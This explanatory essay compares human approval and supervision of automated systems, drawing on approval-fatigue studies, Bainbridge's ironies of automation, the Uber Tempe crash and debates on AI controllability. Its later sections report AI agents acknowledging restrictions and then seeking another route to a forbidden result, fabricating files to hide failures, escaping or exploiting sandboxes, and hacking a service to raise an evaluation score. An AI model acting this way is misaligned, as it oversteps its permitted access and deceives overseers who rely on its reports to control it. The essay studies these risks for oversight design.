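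That check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. So having the testers approve every command on top of the automated check would have added very little.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

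*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt whether it is safe.

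For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

Rules that people write beforehand may not work better than approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Even so, approving actions one at a time blocked more overreach than the participants' own rules did.

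Fatigue also affects people who aren't programmers. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, discusses a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which heavy oversight of AI was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. Surveys like this can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of everyday AI use and programming, found that users often stop overseeing an agent effectively without realising it, so an organisation can't find out how carefully its approvers read by asking them.

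### What makes approvers better

The simplest remedy is to tell approvers more about what they are approving. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which sounds fine, but it had put raw invoice data in the file several steps earlier.

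Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts as in the log, arranged around a statement of what the action would cause, and approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the further gain from rearranging it could be chance.

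The better prompts had drawbacks. Volunteers approved 85.8% of safe requests with the statement of consequences, down from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt, and the median decision took 33 seconds, up from 16. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most approvers, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. That may be why they stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the ordinary prompt, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers.

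Another remedy is for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. An officer who has already written down an estimate of 12% can't anchor on the software's 4%, and any difference between the two figures is on record. The EDPS recommends considering this for tasks that aren't urgent and says it can reduce automation bias.

Medical research offers indirect support. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI make different errors, which partly cancel out. A reviewer already influenced by the AI's answer is likely to share its errors, so fewer of them cancel out. However, the researchers combined separate diagnoses and did not have anyone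 approve an AI's answer.

The Danish recruiters' results complicate the case for this remedy. After seeing the software's list, their own searches produced a fairer selection than those of recruiters who never looked at it. Seeing the machine's answer first evidently doesn't always spoil a person's judgment, at least when they then do independent work.

Judging first also requires the reviewer to do the whole job. At the bank, an officer would spend the full twenty minutes on each file, losing most of the time the software was supposed to save. That might be worth it for a mortgage or a cancer diagnosis, but hardly for a small credit card.

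The evidence that more time helps is suggestive at best. Among the Danish recruiters who used the list, the score was 0.734 for candidates they only saw, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened, and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny produced the fairer outcomes, though the recruiters may also have deliberately balanced their final selection. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took longer when they had more to read, so it can't separate the effect of time from the effect of information.

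Poland's employment offices show what can happen to review when approvers lack authority, but they don't show that approvers with authority will use it well. In the Joint Research Centre's experiments, professionals favoured their employers' interests even when those interests were only implicit. An employer who wants loan officers to refuse profitable but unfair loans probably has to tell them so and not penalise them for refusing.

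Planted errors can test approvers and keep them alert. Software for X-ray screening inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for other kinds of oversight and cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Anthropic's experiment used a planted error only to measure the testers, so it doesn't show whether regular tests with feedback would have improved their performance.

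Such tests would take the bank little staff time. An officer who spends three minutes on each file sees 160 a day, of which one or two contain an error. Adding three files with planted errors would take nine minutes a day and roughly triple the number of errors to find. After a month of 22 working days, the bank would have 66 results for each officer, easily enough to distinguish an officer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 14%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the bank would have to make sure it never paid out a fictional loan.

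### How far the rubber-stamp claim holds

Rubber-stamping, strictly speaking, means approving bad requests as readily as good ones. The volunteers with the ordinary prompt approved 92% of safe requests and 55% of unsafe ones, so they were poor approvers but weren't rubber-stamping. Anthropic's testers came much closer to it, since after 50 prompts they approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, close to the 97% of all requests that Claude Code's users approve.

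So the claim is nearly true of people who answer a long series of similar prompts in which errors are rare and hard to see, but it is false of people who are better at the work than the machine and can consider information beyond its answer, such as the bird spotters and the Danish recruiters. A mortgage officer could belong to either group, depending on the software, the number of files and what managers do when somebody refuses a loan.

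Even approvers who don't just rubber-stamp decisions may not catch enough errors to justify the extra work. At the invented bank, approval made sense only if officers caught more than 56% of errors, the share that supervisors would stop with far less work. The volunteers with the best prompt caught 76% of unsafe requests, and those with the ordinary one caught 45%. But the 56% threshold assumes that supervisors recognise four out of five of the errors an alarm shows them. They may recognise fewer, which would lower the threshold.

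## What supervisors notice, and how fast

A supervised system keeps running while the supervisor works out what is wrong, so someone who recognises every error an hour late may prevent very little. Supervision works only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm*

Engineers treat noticing and understanding as parts of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

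Suppose the invented bank's software makes its 12,000 daily decisions at a steady 500 an hour, around the clock, and the bank waits an hour before paying out each loan. At 10:00, a company that supplies income data changes its format, and the software starts reading annual salaries as monthly ones. Applicants' incomes now appear twelve times higher than they are, and the software approves nearly all of the applications.

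| Step | What happens | Minutes | Time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The approval rate sets off an alarm after 45 minutes, and an officer sees it five minutes later | 50 | 10:50 |
| Understand | The officer opens several files and traces the strange salaries to the supplier | 20 | 11:10 |
| Act | The officer halts all payments | 5 | 11:15 |

The three steps take 75 minutes but the veto window is 60 minutes, so the bank has already paid out the loans from the first 15 minutes, up to 125 in total. An alarm 15 minutes sooner would have prevented all of these payments. But if the officer hasn't studied a loan file for months and needs an hour to see what is wrong, the bank pays out up to 460 loans.

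### The irony of automation

People who supervise machines tend to be slow to understand failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons for this, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. The more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person looking after it, yet that person gets less and less practice. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes the emergencies.

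An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge points out that someone who has only monitored the process for years may have become a beginner again. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Supervisors also lack a feel for what the system is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but a supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

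The first people to supervise an automated process have usually done the work themselves, so the loss of skill may not show for years. The bank's first supervisors would be former loan officers, but the people who replace them may never have judged a loan alone.

Supervisors also struggle with vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

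Vigilance matters less at the bank than in a control room, because the bank's six officers have 360 flagged and sampled files to read each day and don't sit waiting for something to happen. Their weakness is that they mostly look at what the system flags.

Bainbridge also doubts that a person can check decisions that a computer makes faster and from more information. If the bank bought its software because it judges risk better than officers do, an officer who disagrees about a borderline applicant can't easily tell who is right. The objection is weaker for large errors, since anyone can see that a teacher doesn't earn half a million dollars a year.

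Her paper draws on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor automation lose awareness and skill, which makes them slow to take over. The name is slightly confusing, because a person with this problem may still be able to veto everything the system does. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person is on the loop but badly prepared to intervene.

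Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran a 1995 experiment in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The researchers varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail so that everyone had to decide unaided.

People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. They had generally perceived the information but understood it less well. The loss was smaller when people kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working with information to passively receiving it. This suggests that telling supervisors to watch harder won't restore the awareness they lose by not doing the work.

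In a related experiment, Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at several levels of automation (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

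The National Academies review calls this pattern the lumberjack effect. More automation gives better results when all is well, but can make a failure worse. If the bank's software prevents 100 errors every day but makes one breakdown a year last an hour longer, the bank is probably still better off using it. An airline could decide differently, because one slow recovery might kill everyone on board.

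The National Academies found that keeping people partly involved preserves more awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to overcome the problem.

Researchers also disagree about how well such findings carry over to real workplaces. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* noted that only a few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, with mixed results. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, in which models of human behaviour were of little use for predicting performance. The experiments give designers good reason to expect slow takeovers but don't show how slow they will be, so a bank that wants a figure has to stage a failure and time its own officers.

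### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it.

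| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plans a path around an unknown object | Is looking down |
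| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches off the automation | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 miles per hour | Has not yet braked |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

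Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. A driver already watching the road could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

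An alarm as soon as the software identified the emergency would have helped very little. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, as in the earlier braking example, and the alarm sounds 1.2 seconds before impact, the car hits the person before the brakes go on.

Automatic braking could have worked because it doesn't wait for a person to react. The Volvo's factory-fitted system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

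Without those brakes, supervision depended on the operator watching a road where she almost never needed to do anything. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year.

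The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak measures against complacency as a contributing factor. These findings are compatible, because the operator broke a clear rule and Uber had built its safety plan on a kind of attention that people are known to be bad at sustaining. One crash can't show how often such plans fail, but a single lapse was enough for this one to fail.

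When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention, limited the speed to 25 miles per hour and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also removed the one-second delay. The slower speed and automatic brakes made the cars safer even if the monitoring failed to keep the operators alert.

### Supervising AI agents

Unlike the operator in Tempe, a person supervising an AI agent usually has far too much to look at. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires.

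They argue first that an agent working on a long task produces plans, reasoning, commands, messages to other programs and finished work faster than its user can read them. The user must also judge whether the agent is making progress toward their own goal while checking that it does no damage.

People who can't read everything take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first shortcut fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests don't cover the mistake. Suppose an agent plans to tidy up a customer database and deletes some records that only look like duplicates, but every test passes because none was written to check for missing customers. A supervisor who read only the plan and the test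 results would have no reason to intervene.

Meanwhile, the user gets less practice. A programmer who no longer writes code may become worse at spotting faults in it, and someone who has used agents from the start may never learn to spot them. If users correct the agent less because they miss its faults, it looks more reliable than it is.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output. This would make the next round of supervision harder, even if no developer intended it.

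Some parts of this argument have more support than others. This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites evidence that people rely too much on AI, that they use the shortcuts, and that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file. It also cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between parts of the brain.

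The essay study looked at people using AI to do a task, not people supervising an agent, and their lower connectivity while writing may only mean that they were making less effort. The claim that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising is inferred from this research and from older work on automation. The inference is reasonable, given what happened to plant operators, but none of the cited studies followed the same supervisors long enough to measure a decline in the errors they caught. The feedback loop is more speculative, and the paper calls it "potential".

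People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners gives this some support. Mitchell and colleagues counter that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Recent advanced models are also becoming harder to monitor. It is not yet known whether the benefit of experience outweighs the harm from lost practice.

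### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The most detailed recent evidence on what oversight work is like comes from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant every week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

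The tutors supervised after the fact. They skipped most of the 2,493 interactions, which nobody could have followed live. They found the amount of work manageable but repetitive, "like a chore", and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also lacked a shared standard. One tutor objected to some behaviour in one conversation and then to its opposite in another.

In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes:

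- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. Seven of the eight rated themselves as feeling more competent, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't fix this if feedback seldom reaches the system. It also can't supply the missing standard, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant ought to behave.

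The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. It covered eight people and about three weeks on the new interface, with no comparison group, so it is better evidence of problems than of solutions. But it shows that supervision can become dull even when the supervisor has plenty to read.

Tutors used the filter, the most popular change, to find the conversations that interested them most, but a sample chosen that way can't show how often the assistant goes wrong overall. The bank could let its officers choose some files for variety, but it would need to keep the random sample separate.

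Faas and colleagues suspect that setting limits in advance would be more varied work than watching a system live or reading its logs. They note that nobody has yet studied it.

### Remedies, and alarms that miss

Alarms can help supervisors notice a problem sooner, but they don't help much with understanding it. Bainbridge wanted alarms for any rare event that people must notice quickly, and if necessary "alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. A useful alarm would show the bank's officer that recorded salaries have risen twelvefold, not merely that something is unusual.

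The National Academies say that showing people what a system is doing in real time significantly compensates for the out-of-the-loop problem, but that this helps only once something has drawn their attention to the system. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision.

A circuit breaker acts before anyone has understood the problem. If the bank's alarm had also halted payments at 10:45, it would have stopped them 15 minutes before the first bad loans were due to go out, and the officer could have investigated without rushing. But every false alarm would also delay good applicants.

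Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For dangerous failures that develop within seconds, she thinks a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Aircraft are harder because nobody can shut one down in flight. The US Air Force has a system that takes over a fighter's controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. The National Academies say the system has been credited with saving several lives, but may also make pilots more complacent.

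The research on vigilance suggests rotating supervisors and giving them breaks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, but they offer no trial showing how many more errors rested supervisors of agents catch. The timing of breaks also matters. Uber recommended a 20-minute break after every two and a half hours of driving and required one after four and a half. The operator in Tempe had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so neither rule would have helped.

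There is better evidence for manual practice. According to the National Academies, mixing periods of manual work into automated tasks has improved people's engagement, performance with the system and skill retention in experiments. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where hands-on control would be dangerous.

At the bank, each of the six supervisors could judge ten files a week without seeing the software's answer. At twenty minutes a file, that takes 20 hours a week in total and adds about 9% to their work. If the bank picks the files at random, it also gets 60 independent judgments a week to compare with the software's.

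Automated monitors can read everything an agent does and pass the suspicious parts to a person. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But a person who relies on such a monitor sees only what it passes on.

When an automated check misses an error, a person may miss it too. Anthropic's testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the software to detect evidently tended to be hard for people to detect as well. These testers were approving commands one at a time. A supervisor who relies on the same check has even less chance of catching what it misses, because they aren't prompted to look.

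The Tempe crash is an extreme case of this dependence. The alarm relied on the same software that had failed to recognise the woman, so it left almost no time to act. A second monitor helps most when it uses different information. Volvo's system, for example, had its own radar and camera. For an agent that edits files, a simple program could count the records before and after each task.

Some errors will get past every monitor, and the bank can catch those only by checking cases that nothing has flagged. It finds them slowly through its random sample and may find them faster through customers' complaints.

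Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too large to control. An agent that can't find a file and makes one up without reporting it hides a problem in the same way. Making agents stop and report such problems would help supervisors more than longer logs would.

### Choosing by type of task

Approvers and supervisors are weak in different places, so the better choice depends on the speed, reversibility, rarity and visibility of the errors.

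| Type of task | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm follows within seconds | Works only if the system can safely wait | People are too slow without automatic limits |
| Harm takes hours or days | Holds up every decision to stop a few bad ones | Works if people can notice, understand and act in time |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Holds the action until someone answers | Needs a long enough veto window and an alarm that seldom misses |
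| Errors are rare | Approvers get used to agreeing | Attention drifts and skill fades |
| The error is visible in a single case | A careful approver can catch it | Someone catches it only if the case is flagged or sampled |
| The error is visible only across many cases | Each case looks fine | Audits and trends can reveal it |

Some harm happens too fast for anyone to approve or veto the decision first, so neither kind of oversight can prevent it. Supervisors had time to catch the salary error at the bank because the bank had chosen to hold each loan for an hour. A longer hold would have made supervision safer still, but it would also have delayed the loans.

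Rare failures are a problem under either arrangement. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of harmless ones. Supervision has a slight advantage because an alarm's sensitivity doesn't decline when failures are rare, although its owner may forget to test it.

How visible an error is to each reviewer can matter more than the other factors. An approver who sees a trainee's salary listed as $500,000 would probably stop the loan, while a supervisor might never open the file. But a supervisor comparing refusal rates could discover in an afternoon that the software refuses nearly all self-employed applicants, a pattern that approvers would rarely spot.

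Many jobs contain several types of task, so a programmer can supervise a coding agent's edits and still require approval before it deletes a database. The hardest tasks to oversee are those where errors are fast, permanent and hard to see, because neither supervision nor approval gives a person a real chance to prevent them. For plants that could fail that way, Bainbridge advised finding a reliable automatic safeguard or, if the consequences of failure were unacceptable, not building the plant.

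## Would a fully controllable AI system be ordinary software?

Approving or supervising an AI system would be much easier if people controlled it completely. Some who see AI as a tool hope to build such systems. A natural objection is that such a system would just be ordinary software, since software has always done what people told it to do.

The objection depends on what "fully controllable" means. It could mean any of these:

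1. People can always stop or override the system.
2. People can specify what it does in each case.
3. People can verify in advance that it will do it.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. The owner of a dog on a lead can stop the dog but can't specify where it will sniff next. A firework does what its maker specified, and the maker has tested many like it, but nobody can stop it after the fuse burns down.

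### A game, a credit score and an agent

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI but accepts that they can control very simple AI. His example is a tic-tac-toe program that never learns and whose source code people can check. He calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

A tic-tac-toe program can be fully controllable because the game is so small. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and most of those can't occur in a real game. A programmer could write a program that stores the right move for each position, and a second program could play out every possible game to confirm that the first never loses. The user can also close the program at any time.

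The bank's credit-scoring model is harder. Suppose it is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. With invented weights, it might look like this:

*total = −1 − 0.02 × income in thousands of dollars + 0.8 × missed payments*

*risk of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))*

An applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed one payment gets a total of −1.2 and a risk of 23%. That figure comes from weights that a computer fitted to old loans, and nobody at the bank chose it. But people can read the formula and prove things about it that hold for every possible applicant. For instance, the weight on income is negative, so a higher income always lowers the estimated risk.

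They can't prove that the estimates are right, because their accuracy depends on how borrowers behave and on what data the model receives. If the salary error from the earlier example turns $50,000 into $600,000, the model still follows its formula exactly, but the estimated risk falls to about five in a million and the bank makes a bad loan.

A person can't usefully read the formula of a neural network with millions of weights, and testing the network on every possible application isn't practical either. If the application form has 20 fields with ten possible answers each, there are 10²⁰ different applications, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years.

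Now suppose the bank gives an AI agent access to email, customer files and the payment system, and asks it to deal with overdue loans. If the agent chooses among 20 actions at each step, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten steps, before counting the different emails it might write. Staff can usually stop the program, but they can't recall emails it has already sent.

| | Can people stop it? | Can they specify each case? | Can they verify it in advance? |
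|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe program | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every game |
| Credit-scoring model | Yes, until the bank pays out | They choose the data and method, and training sets the weights | They can prove some properties of a simple formula, but not that its estimates are right |
| AI agent | Usually, if somebody notices in time | They set the task and general rules | They can verify limits that other software enforces, but not the agent's choices within them |

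### What different authors mean by control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by asking what a self-driving car does when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and might stop at the gym because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good.

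Only explicit control lets the passenger decide exactly what the car does, but it could get the passenger killed. Under delegated control, the passenger may be safer, but the car makes the decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it over, but cannot have both control and safety.

That conclusion seems hasty for a real car. Its engineers could use implicit control for ordinary requests and add a handle that stops the car immediately, as many trains have. Yampolskiy's argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, where he thinks partial safety is worthless. It doesn't show that a bank can't control its lending software well enough.

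Engineers who write standards use a narrower idea of controllability. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, treats it as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

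An unsafe system is in an "out of control state" when it can't receive or carry out instructions, and losing its connection is enough to put it in that state. So a drone that loses its radio link could be out of control even while flying exactly as its programmers intended.

This definition covers stopping and overriding a system, but not predicting it. The specification notes that controllability can be important where people can't fully explain or verify a system's behaviour, which makes it a substitute for verification. It also allows the controller to be another machine, so a system can meet both conditions with no person in control. Still, the specification calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is clearly right, because a supervisor who can't stop or override a system can only watch it.

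In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control starting from what people want rather than from the machine. In their view, being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals fit together.

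By this definition, a bank with a perfect stop button could still lose control. If it has dismissed its loan officers, it can't lend without the software, so its managers may accept bad decisions rather than switch the software off. But a company that depends on an ordinary payroll program can end up in the same position, so this kind of control doesn't distinguish AI from other software.

### Agents that acknowledge the order and carry on

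Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable AI agent as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs. The agent must also stay useful when nobody is intervening, so an agent that refuses to do anything does not qualify.

The ControlBench benchmark has 900 tasks in six risk categories, such as tampering with trusted software or gaining lasting access to someone else's system. Each task gives the agent a goal and a limit on how far it may go. The agent fails if it continues towards the forbidden result.

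An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, failed 63% of the tasks. Li and colleagues then added safety "skills" from OpenClaw's public collection, and the agent still failed 58%. With a tool that selects skills automatically, it failed 59%. In all three versions, it failed at least 90% of the tasks that involved gathering information about an organisation's internal systems.

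Many of the agents acknowledged the restrictions, added some cautious language, and then looked for another route to the same result. An overseer who read only such an agent's messages might think it had obeyed.

These figures don't show how often agents disobey in everyday work. Li and colleagues generated the tasks using techniques for tricking models into misbehaving. They counted an agent as failing if it gave useful advice towards a forbidden goal, even if it took no action. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model.

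More importantly, the benchmark gave the agent its restrictions as text in its instructions. It therefore shows that written instructions are a poor way to stop an agent, but it is little evidence about a real stop button, such as a program that cuts off the agent's access to the payment system.

To get closer to a real stop button, Li and colleagues propose a layer between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't act directly. The layer would check each action against the current rules, keep a stop order in force until somebody lifts it, and record what happened.

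### The case that AI is no different

Much of that layer could be ordinary software, which is a good reason to think AI doesn't need a special kind of control. A program that blocks payments above $10,000 works the same way whether the request comes from an employee, a spreadsheet or an AI agent. Most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as access limits and circuit breakers, are older than today's AI.

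AI companies use such controls on their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several measures for blocking harmful actions, including security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are environments that keep a program from reaching anything outside. Programmers have long used all of these measures for other software.

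Most ordinary software isn't fully controllable, if that means people have verified everything it will do. Programs have bugs, and programmers rarely prove that a program is free of them. Nobody has proved, for example, that a typical word processor will never lose a document. Uber's failure to plan for people crossing outside a crosswalk was a design error of the kind found in ordinary software.

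An AI system doesn't have to match the tic-tac-toe program to be as controllable as the software banks already use, so the contrast in the original objection is too simple.

### The case that AI is different

Manheim (2024) argues in *AI Is Not Software* that comparing AI to ordinary software hides how differently the two are made. Programmers decide what ordinary software should do, write the instructions, and test whether each part works as expected. If a test fails, they can find the faulty instruction and change it.

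Developers of a generative AI model choose its structure and training data, and an algorithm then produces a huge set of numbers that no person chose. They have no full list of features to test the model against. If it misbehaves, developers usually train it further or change the prompt, because no line of code contains the mistake.

Manheim compares AI to wedding photographs and video calls, which also depend on software. If a photograph is bad, people blame the photographer and don't debug the camera. One reader objected that people sometimes reasonably blame the camera's software, since modern cameras invent some of the detail in a picture. Another pointed out that a model's weights do nothing until a program runs them, so it would be more accurate to say that some common expectations about software fail for AI. A third compared AI's relation to software with a person's relation to chemistry.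 The body runs on chemical processes, but they seldom explain why someone does something.

For oversight, Manheim's point about repairs matters much more than whether AI counts as software. A programmer can fix and test a lending program that charges the wrong interest in leap years. But if an agent sends misleading emails to customers who are behind on payments, more training may make the emails rarer without showing whether they have stopped. A supervisor who reported the problem therefore can't assume it has been fixed.

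A second difference is how agents and ordinary programs respond when they are blocked. An ordinary program that lacks permission to open a file normally shows an error, but an agent may look for another way to get the contents, because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks.

In one example, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox during a test, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* notes that the sandboxed computer was separate from the system that ran the model, and that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. Escaping was also the point of the test, so the result shows that the model was able to escape, but not that it tends to.

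A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, used a weakness in its sandbox to read outside files while a partner company was testing the model. Anthropic called this a low-severity incident, and its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did much more damage while trying to get a better evaluation score.

Ordinary security software can still stop such agents, but it has to meet a higher standard than it does for an ordinary program, where limits mainly guard against accidents. A capable agent may try many ways around a limit, so the bank should test that limit as it would test defences against a human intruder.

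The same ability makes agents useful. The bank wants an agent that can find a customer's new address when the old one fails, and an agent that is good at this will probably also be good at finding files it wasn't supposed to read.

### Testing the dilemma

The original objection can now take the form of a dilemma. If people specify every output in advance, they control the system but have no reason to use AI. A system whose outputs they leave open, keeping only a stop button, is useful but isn't much like ordinary software.

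Programmers don't choose every output of ordinary software in advance. A program that sorts names works on lists its programmer never saw, because the programmer gave it a rule for sorting them. People turn to AI for tasks where they can't write a good enough rule, such as recognising a cat in a photograph or composing a tactful reply to an angry customer.

AI can sometimes help people find the rules. The bank could have a model study old loans and propose a page of lending rules, then check the rules, turn them into a program and run only that program. People would control it as well as they control any other program, and AI would have saved them the work of discovering the rules. The approach fails for jobs that don't fit into rules people can check, such as negotiating with customers by email.

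The second half of the dilemma is sounder. Being able to switch off an agent doesn't make it predictable. A stop button can work perfectly on a system that nobody understands, and it prevents only the harm that someone foresees.

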